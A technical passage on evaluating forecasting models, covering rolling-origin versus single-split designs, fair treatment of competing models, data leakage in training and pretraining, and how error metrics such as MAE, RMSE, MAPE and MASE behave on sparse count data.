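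The Protocol Sensitivity Score compares rankings using Kendall's τ. Three models form three pairs, and τ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by three. The score is 1 − τ, averaged over the seven horizons. It is 0 for identical rankings, 2 for a complete reversal and, on average, 1 for unrelated rankings. With three models, each pair in the opposite order adds two-thirds to the score at that horizon. For example, if one design ranks XGBoost first, SARIMA second and the naive forecast last, and the other swaps the first two, τ is 1/3 and the score at that horizon is 0.67.

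The score gives a swap at the bottom of the ranking the same weight as a swap at the top, so Monahan and da Silva also recorded whether the winner changed. They counted the winner as changed if the two designs had different winners on at least four of the seven horizons.

Neither number means much without a baseline, since some reshuffling would occur however carefully the analyst worked. To get one, they kept the design fixed, changed one minor convention, and refitted everything. They moved the end of the training data by one or three months in the single split, and the refitting dates by fifteen days in the rolling design.

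| Models | Difference between the two runs | Score, Europe | Winner changed, Europe | Score, US | Winner changed, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Single split or rolling origin | 0.801 | 35.3% | 0.772 | 31.5% |
| 3 | Rolling origin, refits moved 15 days | 0.230 | 4.9% | 0.237 | 6.3% |
| 3 | Single split, end of training moved | 0.072 | 0.8% | 0.065 | 1.2% |
| 9 | Single split or rolling origin | 0.540 | 60.2% | 0.550 | 67.4% |
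| 9 | Rolling origin, refits moved 15 days | 0.251 | 22.8% | 0.273 | 27.4% |
| 9 | Single split, end of training moved | 0.157 | 27.2% | 0.169 | 16.2% |

With three models, switching designs changed the winner far more often than changing a convention did. The average European score of 0.801 means that, on average, 1.2 of the three pairs of models swapped order, not far from the 1.5 expected if the rankings were unrelated. The rankings disagreed most for forecasts one day ahead, where the score was 0.91.

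With nine models, the winner changed at most stations even though the score fell. The added models included the seasonal naive forecast, exponential smoothing and a second tree-based method. The order of many pairs among the nine was never in doubt, which lowered the average, but several good models could now come first. Just moving the refitting dates by two weeks changed the winner among the nine at more than a fifth of the European stations, and few papers report those dates. Neither set of models included a neural network, so the study can't show how often the evaluation design would determine whether a network or a classical model wins.

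The 35.3% figure is uncertain. Neighbouring stations behave alike, so Monahan and da Silva resampled whole countries, which gave an interval of 22% to 48%. They also froze the procedure and ran it once on stations they had not yet examined. The winner changed at 20.3% of 271 further background stations and 23.1% of 520 traffic and industrial stations. For three models, "a fifth to a third" is probably a better summary than "a third".

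### A control that measured the wrong thing

In Monahan and da Silva's first attempt at the fifteen-day baseline, moving the refitting dates also moved the forecast origins, so the two runs scored different days. The European score was 0.721, almost as high as for switching designs, which would have suggested that the choice of design matters hardly more than a minor calendar detail. When they kept every scored day and horizon the same, the score dropped to 0.230, so most of the reshuffling in the first attempt apparently came from the change in test sample.

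That control could not isolate the effect of a convention, but it helps in deciding whether to trust a winner. Two years of monthly origins give only about 24 errors per horizon at each station. In a similar control with nine models, the two runs shared 0.5% of their scored targets, and the winner changed at 85.9% of stations. Switching designs while keeping the targets fixed changed the winner at 60.2% of stations. Changing the two dozen test days can evidently alter a ranking at least as much as changing the design.

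### The 637-day gap

The main objection to the study is that the winner might have changed only because the single split used stale models. To match the Elche study, Monahan and da Silva trained those models on only the first 75% of the data that preceded the test period. At the median European station, this left 637 days between the end of training and the start of testing, and few analysts would leave that much data unused. The rolling design trained right up to each origin.

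They therefore repeated the European analysis with training data that ran right up to the test period. The average score fell only from 0.801 to 0.773. Scores at individual stations moved up or down by an average of 0.073, less than the smallest possible change in one station's score. The gap between training and testing therefore explains little of the reshuffling. However, they report this check only for the score, not for how often the winner changed.

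The check makes the remaining difference harder to explain. Without the gap, both designs enter the test period with models fitted to the same data, and the rolling design then adds at most two more years of training data. It would be surprising if this alone made the rankings nearly unrelated. Monahan and da Silva specify when fitting stops in the single split, but not whether the fitted models keep receiving new observations. The shared monthly origins suggest that they do. If they don't, the study is partly comparing models that receive last week's pollution readings with models that don't, which would make the change in rankings much less surprising.

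Another of their results fits that suspicion. They computed the set of models that a statistical procedure could not distinguish from the best one. This set contained all three models in 65.3% of cases in the rolling design, but in only 9.1% in the single split. At least one model therefore fell clearly behind much more often when the analysts fitted the models only once.

The Elche result did not replicate when Monahan and da Silva reran the analysis on a more complete record from the same station. XGBoost's one-day skill in the rolling design was +0.13 instead of −0.19. With a stricter data filter, closer to the original study's, the skill was negative again, but SARIMA still did not beat XGBoost. Under the procedure used for the other stations, Elche had the same winner in both designs and was among the most stable tenth of the European stations, so the station that prompted the study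 is a poor example of the effect.

### Which winner to believe

The single split estimates how well a model forecasts if the analyst fits it once without refitting, and the rolling design estimates how well it forecasts with monthly refits. A different winner under the rolling design therefore does not show which design was right. An agency that refits every month has reason to prefer the rolling estimate, but Monahan and da Silva did not check whether the rolling winner forecast better in a later period.

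The winner can change even when the choice of model matters little, and many of the changes were between models that forecast about equally well. In a formal test, accuracy differed significantly at only 83 of the 425 European stations, and the rankings changed less at those stations than at the others.

To find out which design chooses better, a researcher has to use each one to pick a model and then score the picks on data neither has used. Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021), in *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, did this with 3,111 series, most of them daily, and 50 machine-learning models, including small neural networks. They used each of ten procedures to choose a model on the first 70% of a series, then used the last 30% to determine which model was best.

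The ten procedures picked the best model only 7% to 10% of the time, compared with 2% for a random pick. But when they missed it, the model they chose was usually almost as accurate. With a rolling-origin design in blocks, the chosen model's error was typically 0.28% above that of the best available one. With a single holdout, the typical excess was 0.58%, the largest of the ten. Even shuffled cross-validation did better, at 0.32%.

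The success rates are low partly because they were measured on the last 30% of each series, which is itself a single held-out window where luck helps determine which model does best. The typical figures also don't show that every procedure made large mistakes on some series. All 50 candidates predicted from the same lagged values, so they may have differed less from one another than a network does from exponential smoothing.

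The choice of procedure mattered more for short series. Among the 371 series with fewer than 1,000 values, the typical excess error was 2.25% for the single holdout and 1.39% for the rolling design. Nearly all of the study's series had at least 500 values, whereas the IT department has 104 values.

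## Giving both models the same information and effort

Even a rolling-origin evaluation can pick the wrong winner if the analyst treats the competitors differently. A comparison on equal terms meets four conditions:

- At every origin, each model may use the same past values and the same outside variables.
- The analyst refits or updates every model on the same schedule.
- Every model gets comparable tuning.
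- The analyst scores every model on the same targets.

Comparable tuning includes the choice of error measure that each model minimises during training. Hewamalage and colleagues describe researchers who train only their own method on absolute error, train competing models on squared error, and then compare them all on absolute error. Squared error is lowest on average when a model forecasts the mean of the possible outcomes, and absolute error is lowest when it forecasts the median, so the competing models are trained to forecast the wrong quantity for the comparison.

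### Equally good models, unequal updates

Suppose a weekly series fluctuates around a fixed mean. Each week's deviation from the mean is 0.9 times the previous week's, plus noise with variance 1. A network and an ARIMA model have both learned this rule exactly, and the analyst tests them over 104 weeks. The network receives each new value and forecasts one week ahead, while the ARIMA model forecasts all 104 weeks from the end of the training data.

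At horizon h, the expected squared error of the best possible forecast is (1 − 0.81ʰ)/0.19. This is 1 for the next week and approaches 5.26 for distant weeks. Averaged over the test period, the results are:

| Forecaster | Test values it receives | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Network | each one as it arrives | 1.00 |
| ARIMA | each one as it arrives | 1.00 |
| Naive forecast | each one as it arrives | 1.05 |
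| ARIMA | none | 5.05 |

The network appears to cut the error by 80%, although the two models would make identical forecasts if given the same data. The naive forecast appears to do almost as well, so including it would have exposed the problem. On a random walk, the frozen forecast's average error would be 52.5 times the one-step error.

It is easy to give the network more information by mistake, because ARIMA software usually forecasts a whole path from the end of the training data, while typical network code slides a window over the actual test values. *Are Deep Learning Models Practically Good as Promised?* points out that researchers tested many neural models only one step ahead, which does not match uses that need forecasts several steps ahead.

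### Daily refits against one training run

Unequal treatment can also favour the classical models. In *Proactive Road Safety Intervention in Australia*, Mihăiţă, Cheung and colleagues (2026) forecast daily near misses in local government areas of New South Wales, counting a near miss whenever a connected vehicle braked, cornered or accelerated beyond a set force. They made one-day-ahead forecasts over the last 35 days of data and refitted the classical and tree-based models every day. They trained the LSTM and N-BEATS, another neural forecaster, only once and then updated them with new counts.

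| Model | Times fitted | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 35 | 162.21 | 206.07 |
| LSTM | 1 | 163.92 | 225.16 |
| Exponential smoothing | 35 | 168.41 | 214.67 |
| Random forest | 35 | 179.15 | 223.81 |
| N-BEATS | 1 | 180.75 | 229.34 |

Mihăiţă and colleagues call the comparison fair because every model received the same series, but that meets only the first condition. They sensibly treat ARIMA and the LSTM as comparable, since they ran no significance test. The two models' absolute errors differ by about 1%, a gap that daily retraining might well have closed. N-BEATS would have needed a 10% improvement to catch up, which is more than Zanotti's retail models usually lost when they weren't refitted. But the near-miss data run from April 2020 to December 2021, when lockdowns repeatedly changed the amount of traffic, so retraining may have mattered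 more than it did for the retail models.

The classical models may have been at a disadvantage too. Near misses were more common on weekdays than at weekends, yet the winning ARIMA model had no weekly term. The study also has no naive or seasonal naive forecast, so it can't show whether any of the eight models was more accurate than repeating the count from the same day a week earlier.

The errors also seem too large to be averages over areas, each with its own model, as Mihăiţă and colleagues describe them. ARIMA's mean absolute error of 162 and average percentage error of about 20% suggest a typical count of roughly 800 near misses a day. But only about a fifth of the areas recorded more than 10,000 in 21 months, or 16 a day, while the overall daily count averaged about 1,000. The errors look more like those of one series for the whole state, in which case the ranking depends on just 35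 forecasts per model.

### When unequal treatment is fair

If refitting ARIMA takes seconds and retraining a network takes all night, a department may reasonably compare ARIMA refitted weekly with a network retrained quarterly, because that is how it would run them. This comparison shows which procedure is worth using, but not which model would forecast better on the same schedule. Running each model on both schedules would answer both questions. If the network loses to ARIMA refitted daily but beats ARIMA fitted once, ARIMA's advantage comes from the refitting.

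A fair comparison also needs a fair measure of computing time. *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?* (2026) reports each strategy's computing time relative to full updating, measured in a single session on the same 2,000 series. *The cost of ensembling* (2025) uses weekly retraining as its practical benchmark for daily data because few organisations retrain every day.

Both models should get the same information unless the comparison is testing their ability to use it. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, ran the same pretrained forecaster, Chronos-2, with and without covariates, which are outside variables such as prices or promotions. On 42 tasks, its error was 47.0% below the seasonal naive forecast's with covariates and 40.9% below without them. Comparing only the 47.0% figure with the result of a model run without covariates would credit the network with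 a gain that came from the extra data. The covariates must also be available when the forecast is made, so a model can use a temperature forecast for next Tuesday but not the temperature recorded that day.

### Which baselines a claim needs

A baseline tests a simpler explanation for a good result, so the right choice depends on the claim.

| Claim | Baseline | Simpler explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
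| The model forecasts usefully | Naive forecast | The latest value is enough |
| It forecasts a seasonal series usefully | Seasonal naive forecast | Last season's value is enough |
| Neural models beat classical ones | Well-tuned classical models and combinations of them | The classical models were badly set up |
| The network's complexity helps | Linear regression on the same inputs | The inputs did the work |
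| Pretraining helps | The same network trained only on the series at hand | The architecture did the work |

For low counts, the third row should include a count regression. Hyndman (2026), in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, considers poor statistical baselines the biggest problem in the literature on pretrained forecasters, citing a 2024 critique by Christoph Bergmeir. Papers often under-tune the statistical models, or test them one at a time even though combining them made them strong benchmarks.

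In *TFB*, a benchmark covering thousands of series, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared four recent neural models with linear regression and with vector autoregression, which forecasts several series linearly from their joint past. The papers that introduced the neural models had included neither of these simple models. On NASDAQ share data, vector autoregression had an error of 0.462, against 0.522 for the best neural model. Linear regression had the lowest error on wind data, by a small margin. On influenza data, however, linear regression's error was 4.856, nearly six times that of the best neural model, so a single simple baseline is not enough.

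### How the future gets into the training data

*4Cast Lab* (2026), which presents an open-source forecasting app, defines leakage as using information during training that would not have been available at forecast time. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) adds that the intended use matters. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a one-day-ahead model that uses statistics for the whole of today. Nobody can run it before midnight, so for staff who work nine to five it is in practice a same-day model.

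Rescaling is a common source of leakage. Networks usually train better on small numbers, so analysts often rescale a series to run from 0 to 1. If they take the minimum and maximum from the whole series, the scaling contains information from the test set, as *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) warns. Suppose the training counts never exceed 6 but one test week has 14. A network whose output can't exceed 1 could forecast at most 6 if the analyst scaled with training data alone, but up to 14 with the leaky scaling. An ordinary linear regression would make the same forecasts either way, so this leak can help one model and not another.

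Smoothing can leak much more. Suppose the incident counts are pure noise, which nobody can forecast, and the analyst replaces each input with a centred three-week average. The input dated week 91 is then the average of weeks 90, 91 and 92. A regression on this input alone appears to explain a third of the variance in week 92's count, because the input already includes that count. Some studies also smooth the test values, which replaces the real target with an easier one.

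Rolling features cause the same problem when they include the target week. Suppose the inputs for week 92 are the three previous counts and a four-week average that ends in week 92. The target then equals four times the average minus the sum of the three counts, and a linear regression will find that formula. *4Cast Lab* warns users when a single predictor reproduces the target, but here all four predictors are needed to reproduce it. Whether a feature leaks also depends on the forecast horizon. The count from the week before the target is available for a one-week-ahead forecast but not for a four-week-ahead forecast.

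Randomly splitting overlapping windows can put the same values in both the training and test sets. If each window has four consecutive weeks as targets and the analyst puts a random 20% of the windows in the test set, more than 99% of the test values will also be targets in at least one training window. The result that can justify shuffled cross-validation doesn't apply here, because it requires uncorrelated errors, and errors several steps ahead are correlated even for a perfect model. With a chronological split, test inputs can safely include values from before the split date, since the forecaster would have had them.

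Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, trained an LSTM on 1,462 daily temperatures and compared building the windows before and after splitting the data. In ten-fold cross-validation, building the windows first made the error look up to 20.5% lower. With a single chronological split, the difference was typically below 5%. Overlap between training and test windows may not fully explain the effect. The folds were consecutive blocks, so only windows near the edges overlapped, and larger windows, which overlap more, showed a smaller effect. Building windows separately within each fold also removes the fold's first few days from the test targets, so the two versions were tested on slightly different days.

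Revised data are harder to notice. An agency may correct a figure months after publishing it, and a backtest on today's file then gives the model a value that nobody had at the forecast origin. *TS-Arena* keeps every version of its data so that researchers can reconstruct what was available at any given time.

Running the whole procedure on random numbers exposes many of these leaks. A model that consistently beats the training mean on noise must be getting information from the test period. This check would catch the smoothed inputs and the rolling average above, but probably not the scaling.

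### Test windows that disappear

A comparison can also go wrong when some test windows are left out of the score. To save time, software processes test windows in batches, and a common setting called "drop last" discards the final batch if it is incomplete. Qiu and colleagues examined this on the ETTh2 dataset, whose test set has 2,880 values. Using 512 values as input to forecast the next 336 gives 2,033 windows. A batch size of 32 discards the last 17 windows, while a batch size of 512 discards the last 497, almost a quarter of the total.

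| Batch size | Windows dropped | PatchTST error | FEDformer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4203 | 0.4120 |
| 32 | 17 | 0.4138 | 0.4084 |
| 64 | 49 | 0.3999 | 0.4022 |
| 512 | 497 | 0.3483 | 0.3736 |

FEDformer outperforms PatchTST, another transformer, on the full test, but PatchTST does better when 49 windows are discarded. If the forecasts stayed the same, PatchTST's average error on those 49 windows was about 1.25, three times its overall average. The discarded windows always come from the end of the test period, which was unusually hard to forecast here.

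Qiu and colleagues object to dropping windows unless all methods do it the same way. Their figures support a stricter rule of dropping none, because the winner changes even when both models use the same batch size. Later papers, including *Scaling Law for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) and *K²VAE* (2025), turn off the setting that drops windows.

### Pretrained forecasters and the data they have seen

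An analyst who trains a network can check its training data, but someone else chose the data for a pretrained forecaster, and the records may be incomplete. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced the datasets behind 22 published models. Of the 401 datasets they identified, only 6% (about 24) had never appeared in any model's pretraining or fine-tuning data. Only these could in principle support a comparison of all 22 models on series that none had trained on.

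Meyer and colleagues call this overlap direct leakage. Australian electricity demand, for example, served as pretraining data for two of the models and as supposedly unseen test data for two others. Overlap is hard to spot because people rename, rescale and resample datasets. One electricity dataset circulates under at least three names.

The effect of leakage can be large, though its size is uncertain. GIFT-Eval, which introduces a benchmark for pretrained forecasters, compares two versions of a model called Moirai. One version's training data contained 0.1% of the test data. On the affected datasets, that version's average percentage error was lower by 8 points at short horizons and 29 points at long ones, and the largest model gained most. However, the two versions' training data also differed in other ways, so leakage may not explain the whole gap. Several figures in Meyer and colleagues'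 table of these results also appear twice under different datasets, which makes the averages less reliable.

Indirect leakage can occur without shared data, because a model trained on one series through a crisis has learned something about other series that the crisis affected. Meyer and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz on public transport in Madrid that left the metro series out of training. The mean absolute error was 248 when the bus, road and train series in the training data extended into the metro's test period, and 439 when they stopped before it.

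Meyer and colleagues then tested whether a much weaker signal would also leak. They trained a small transformer on 484 series, including seven stock indices, and used it to forecast the S&P 500 in 2020. In one version the indices ended in December 2019, and in the other they continued through the pandemic crash. The extra data made up about 1,600 of 205,000 training values. Up to the start of May, the mean absolute error was about 190 with the extra data and 217 without it, and the version with the extra data did better for eight of ten seeds. After that, the two versions were equally accurate on average. The ten seeds show that the result isn't just an accident of training, but the test covered only one crash and one index. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that the size of this effect in real pretrained forecasters is largely unknown.

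### Remedies

GIFT-Eval provides a pretraining corpus of about 230 billion values and a separate test set of 177 million, which developers are supposed to leave out of training. *TS-Arena* objects that this rule restricts what developers can train on, and that nothing prevents them from training later models on the published test data.

Shchur and colleagues instead require developers to report any overlap with the benchmark. They replace a model's results on the affected tasks with those of Chronos-Bolt, an older pretrained forecaster, so that all models have scores on the same tasks. When they dropped the ten tasks that at least one model had trained on, the ranking did not change. This gives some reassurance about direct leakage, but they had to leave out one model with overlap on 28 of the 100 tasks. The check relies on honest reporting and does not cover indirect leakage. It also ignores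 training on the same data at another frequency, such as daily instead of hourly values, which Meyer and colleagues count as leakage. The replacement rule would also benefit a model weaker than Chronos-Bolt that reported an overlap.

Meyer and colleagues would let developers train on any data, but require every test value to be later than the newest training data of any model in the comparison. Registering forecasts in advance, as on *TS-Arena*, meets this requirement automatically. For a series with a value every 15 minutes, each model has 14 minutes to submit its forecast. The platform began with 186 energy series. However, its published results for 2025 come from a backtest rather than registered forecasts. The backtest included each model only from its release date.

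Models also join live benchmarks at different times, which again gives them unequal targets. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) makes fairness between early and late entrants one of its design principles. *TS-Arena* compares two models only on rounds that both entered. Another live benchmark, Impermanent, is closer to the incident example. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* describes its task as forecasting GitHub activity, such as new issues and pull requests.

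Shchur and colleagues reply that developers can't wait months for outcomes each time they change a model, so they see live tests as a complement to fixed benchmarks. A department choosing between finished models has less reason to object to live tests. Its incident records have probably never been in a public dataset, but information about a worldwide software failure could still leak indirectly into a backtest. If the department saves every model's forecast each Monday before the week's incidents occur, neither direct nor indirect leakage can affect the scores. After one quarter it will have 13 forecasts from each model, as many as in its original test window.

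## Point error metrics on count data

Even when two models have the same information, tuning and test weeks, the winner may depend on the error metric. In the earlier table of naive and smoothing forecasts for weeks 92 to 97, the naive forecast has the lower mean absolute error (1.50 against 1.52), but smoothing has the lower root mean squared error (1.71 against 2.04). The naive forecast missed week 95 by 4 incidents, and that one miss accounts for 16 of its total squared error of 25.

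### One distribution, three best forecasts

The best point forecast is the mean of the possible outcomes for squared error and the median for absolute error. For percentage error, which divides each error by the outcome, it is what Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, calls the (−1)-median. This is the median of the distribution obtained by multiplying the probability of each outcome y by 1/y and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The reweighting favors small outcomes, so the (−1)-median is never above the ordinary median.

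*Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) uses an example from *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (Kolassa, 2020), a skewed distribution with a mean of 2. The best forecast is 2 for squared error, 1.68 for absolute error and 0.69 for percentage error. Even someone who knew the distribution exactly would need three different forecasts to do well on all three metrics.

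Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset value to show how badly a mismatch between forecast and metric can mislead. A "statistician" knew the process and forecast the true mean every day, while a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The pessimist had the lower mean absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, and an average percentage error about one-eighteenth of the statistician's. The statistician had the lower mean squared error, 5.07 against 7.61. When the statistician forecast the median instead, their mean absolute error fell to 0.86, below the pessimist's. Gneiting therefore recommends that whoever requests a forecast either announce the metric in advance or name the summary they want, such as the mean or median, and score it with a metric that fits.

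### Forecasting zero every week

Suppose a branch office has a Poisson number of incidents each week, with a mean of 0.6 and independent weeks. About 55% of weeks have no incidents, so the median is 0. Always forecasting 0 gives a mean absolute error of 0.60, while always forecasting the true mean gives 0.66. The zero forecast therefore scores better on this metric, even though it implies that the office will never have another incident. The ranking reverses under mean squared error, which is 0.96 for the zero forecast and 0.60 for the true mean.

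Raising the forecast from 0 to the true mean of 0.6 adds 0.6 to the absolute error in every empty week and subtracts 0.6 in every other week, however many incidents that week has. Forecasting 0 therefore has a lower absolute error in any window where more than half the weeks are empty, which happens in 64% of thirteen-week windows. Forecasting the true mean has a lower squared error whenever the thirteen weeks contain at least four incidents in total, which happens in 95% of windows.

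Absolute error can also hide differences between models. As Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues (2022) point out in *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts*, the median of a Poisson distribution stays at 0 until the mean reaches about 0.693. A model that captures a rise from 0.3 to 0.6 incidents a week should still forecast 0 to minimize expected absolute error, so it scores the same as a model that misses the rise.

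*How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026) compared neural forecasters of different sizes on daily rainfall. About 73% of the days were dry, so the median forecast was zero on most days. The largest model was 35 times the size of the smallest, but their scores on MASE, a rescaled absolute error, barely differed. On at least 97% of test windows, each larger model scored exactly the same as the smallest. Forecasting no rain at all would have scored 0.6398, exactly the same as the 46-million-parameter model.

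### Training on the metric that the paper reports

A neural network's point forecast depends on the loss function chosen to train it, whereas a count regression normally forecasts the mean. Suppose a network trained on absolute error and a Poisson regression both learn the branch office's distribution perfectly. The network then forecasts the median, which is 0, and the regression forecasts the mean, which is 0.6. The network appears 9% better on mean absolute error, but the regression appears 21% better on root mean squared error. Because both models learned the same distribution, neither result is evidence that one type of model is better than the other.

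The analyst can fix the comparison on absolute error by using the median of the regression's predicted distribution as its forecast. That median is 0, so the models tie. Tichy and colleagues use the median whenever they compute absolute errors. This is harder with a network that outputs only a mean, because the analyst has to retrain it on absolute error or assume a distribution around its forecast.

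Researchers disagree about how often the choice of metric matters. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* compared average rankings in a large empirical study and found only small discrepancies between metrics. Hewamalage and colleagues report that the same study found no significant difference in accuracy when models were trained on one metric and evaluated on another. This is plausible for series with high counts, since a Poisson distribution with a mean of 100 also has a median of 100, but it is a poor guide to series where most values are zero.

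*Are Gradient Boosting Models Suitable for Intermittent Demand Forecasting?* (2026) studied intermittent demand, meaning demand with many zeros. CatBoost ranked first on mean absolute error but performed poorly on a scaled squared error, which the paper attributes to occasional large errors. Forecasts close to the median would also produce large errors whenever demand jumps, so CatBoost may partly have been forecasting a different summary of demand from its competitors.

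### RMSE and MAE

Write e for the outcome minus the forecast. The two simplest metrics are

RMSE = √(mean of e²)

MAE = mean of |e|

Both are in the units of the data and work for any count, including zero. The table gives the long-run scores of three constant forecasts for the branch office on these metrics and the ones explained below.

| Metric | Always 0 | Always 0.6 | Always 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
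| RMSE | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| MAE | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| MAPE, leaving out empty weeks | 100% | 49% | 14% |
| MAPE, dividing by 0.01 in empty weeks | 45% | about 3,300% | about 5,500% |
| sMAPE | 90% | 140% | 119% |
| MASE | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| RMSSE | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

Forecasting the true mean minimises expected squared error, but one extreme week can dominate RMSE. Suppose a department with a Poisson mean of 2 has an outage that causes 14 incidents in one of its thirteen test weeks. A forecast of 2 then has a squared error of 144 in that week, against about 24 for the other twelve weeks combined. The corresponding absolute errors are 12 and about 13. A comparison on RMSE may therefore depend almost entirely on which model happened to forecast higher in the outage week.

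### Percentage errors

The mean absolute percentage error is

MAPE = mean of 100 × |e| / y

where y is the outcome. In three surveys of businesses that Gneiting cites, published between 1995 and 2007, 44% to 52% of respondents used percentage errors, against 6% to 10% for squared error. MAPE is undefined as soon as one outcome is zero. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) simulated several kinds of series to compare classical models with TimesFM-3, a pretrained forecaster from Google. Every intermittent series contained a zero, so MAPE could not be computed for any of them. On another kind of series, MAPE put TimesFM-3 slightly ahead of ARIMA, 2.80% to 2.86%, while MASE ranked ARIMA first at every series length from 48 upwards.

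One workaround is to leave out the zeros, as *Hopformer* (2026) does for its MAPE figures. For the branch office, this makes a constant forecast of 1, which is 67% too high, look far better than the true mean. MAPE usually favours forecasts that are too low, though. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, repeat an example in which the outcomes are spread evenly between 10 and 50. A forecast of 22 has a lower MAPE than the mean of 30, because the same error counts for more when the outcome is small. Removing the zeros from a sparse series pushes the best-scoring forecast back up, because the analyst then scores only weeks with at least one incident.

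Another workaround is to stop the denominator from falling below a small constant, as *A Predict-then-Correct Loop Based on Few-Shot Continuous Contextual Bandit for Demand Forecasting* (2026) does. With a constant of 0.01, a forecast of 0.6 in a week with a count of 0 counts as an error of 6,000%, so forecasting 0 now scores far better than forecasting the true mean. Changing the constant to 0.001 would make the true mean's score about ten times worse, even with the same forecasts and outcomes.

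WAPE, also called WMAPE among other names, divides the total absolute error by the total of the outcomes, which avoids most divisions by zero. It is undefined only when a window has no incidents, but at 0.1 incidents a week that happens in 27% of thirteen-week windows. On a single series, WAPE ranks models in the same order as MAE, so forecasting 0 still beats forecasting the true mean, with an error of 100% against 110%.

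The symmetric version is

sMAPE = mean of 200 × |e| / (|y| + |forecast|)

If the outcome is zero, every positive forecast has an sMAPE of 200%, whether it is 0.001 or 50. If both outcome and forecast are zero, the formula gives 0/0, which the table counts as no error. With that convention, raising a constant forecast from 0 to 0.001 raises the branch office's sMAPE from 90% to 200%. The true mean has the worst score of the three forecasts in the table.

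### Scaled and relative errors

Scaled errors divide by the size of the typical change from one period to the next in the training data:

MASE = MAE / (mean of |yₜ − yₜ₋₁| in training)

RMSSE = √(mean of e² / mean of (yₜ − yₜ₋₁)² in training)

For seasonal data, analysts often base the denominator on the change from one season to the next instead. All models share the denominator, so on a single series MASE ranks them as MAE does and RMSSE ranks them as RMSE does. The scaling can change the ranking only when an analyst combines errors across series.

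On sparse series, the denominator can be very small or zero. An office that averages one incident a year has a 22% chance of having none in 78 training weeks, which leaves both metrics undefined. *Hopformer* reports MASE as undefined in such cases instead of substituting a small number. If the training weeks contain a single incident somewhere in the middle, the average weekly change is 2/77, or 0.026. A forecast of 0 for all thirteen test weeks then has a MASE of 0 if no incident occurs and about 3 if one does.

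MASE divides a model's error by the naive forecast's one-step error in the training period, so a value below 1 does not necessarily mean that the model beat the naive forecast in the test period, although it is often read that way. Hewamalage and colleagues show an example in which the level of the series shifts at the forecast origin and the model has a MASE above 1 even though it is more accurate than the benchmark in the test period. Forecasts several steps ahead may also have a MASE above 1 simply because they are harder than the one-step forecasts in the denominator.

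Relative errors compare models within the test period by dividing each model's error by a benchmark's error on the same target. With counts, the benchmark is often exactly right, which leaves the ratio undefined. This happens with the naive forecast in weeks 96 and 97 of the earlier table, and it would happen in 42% of weeks for the branch office. Dividing a model's MAE by the benchmark's MAE avoids the problem unless the benchmark is right every week.

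### R²

The coefficient of determination, R², compares a model's squared errors with the variation in the test window:

R² = 1 − (sum of e²) / (sum of (y − ȳ)²)

Here ȳ is the mean of the test outcomes, so a model with an R² of 0 has the same squared error as a constant forecast of ȳ. Nobody could have made that forecast at the time, because the test outcomes were not yet known.

For the branch office, R² makes a perfect model look useless. No constant forecast can have a smaller sum of squared errors than the window's mean, so a forecast of the true mean, 0.6, can never have a positive R². Over thirteen weeks, its R² is typically about −0.08. In the earlier six-week table, R² is −0.13 for smoothing and −0.61 for the naive forecast.

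When neighbouring values are similar, a model can have a high R² without having learned much. In the earlier example, where each week's deviation is 0.9 times the previous week's plus noise, the naive forecast has an R² of about 0.80 over a long window, and the best possible forecast has 0.81. A network that scores 0.80 on such a series has shown no advantage over repeating the last value. Replacing ȳ with the training mean would give a benchmark that a forecaster could have used, but still a weak one for this series.

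### The noise floor

Even a perfect model can't forecast the random part of a count. If the count has a Poisson distribution with mean λ, its variance is also λ, so a forecaster who knows λ exactly still has an RMSE of √λ. That is 0.77 incidents (129% of the mean) when the mean is 0.6, and 10 incidents (10% of the mean) when the mean is 100. Raw errors therefore make busy series look harder to forecast, and percentage errors make quiet series look harder.

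Tichy and colleagues demonstrated this with retail sales from the M5 competition. For each recorded sale, they drew an expected sales rate that could have produced it, so that the sales at any given rate followed a Poisson distribution. The resulting forecast is equally good in every department by construction, though it is not a real forecast because it uses the outcomes.

| Department | Mean sales per product, store and day | MAE | Total absolute error as a share of sales |
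|---|---|---|---|
| Foods 3 | 2.45 | 0.901 | 37% |
| Household 1 | 1.49 | 0.740 | 50% |
| Hobbies 2 | 0.32 | 0.244 | 77% |

A manager looking at MAE would try to improve the food forecasts first, while one looking at percentage errors would start with hobbies. To avoid this conflict, Tichy and colleagues group forecasts by their predicted value and compare each group's error with that of a perfect Poisson forecast. They don't group by outcome, because selecting days that turned out busy would make even a perfect forecast look too low.

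The noise floor also makes real improvements look small. Suppose the true mean is 2 incidents a week and one model always forecasts 2.5. Its RMSE is 1.50, while a perfect model's is 1.41. Removing a 25% error in the expected count improves RMSE by only 6%. Two models tested on the same weeks are subject to the same noise, so their ranking is still meaningful, but a short window may not be enough to detect a difference this small.

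The Poisson floor is only a reference point. Overdispersed counts have a higher floor, and limits on the possible outcomes, such as a shop running out of stock, can produce a lower one. Errors on many busy series are also far above the Poisson floor. The ARIMA model for near misses in New South Wales had an RMSE of 206 on what looked like 800 to 1,000 near misses a day, where Poisson noise alone would give about 30.

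### Disagreement about remedies

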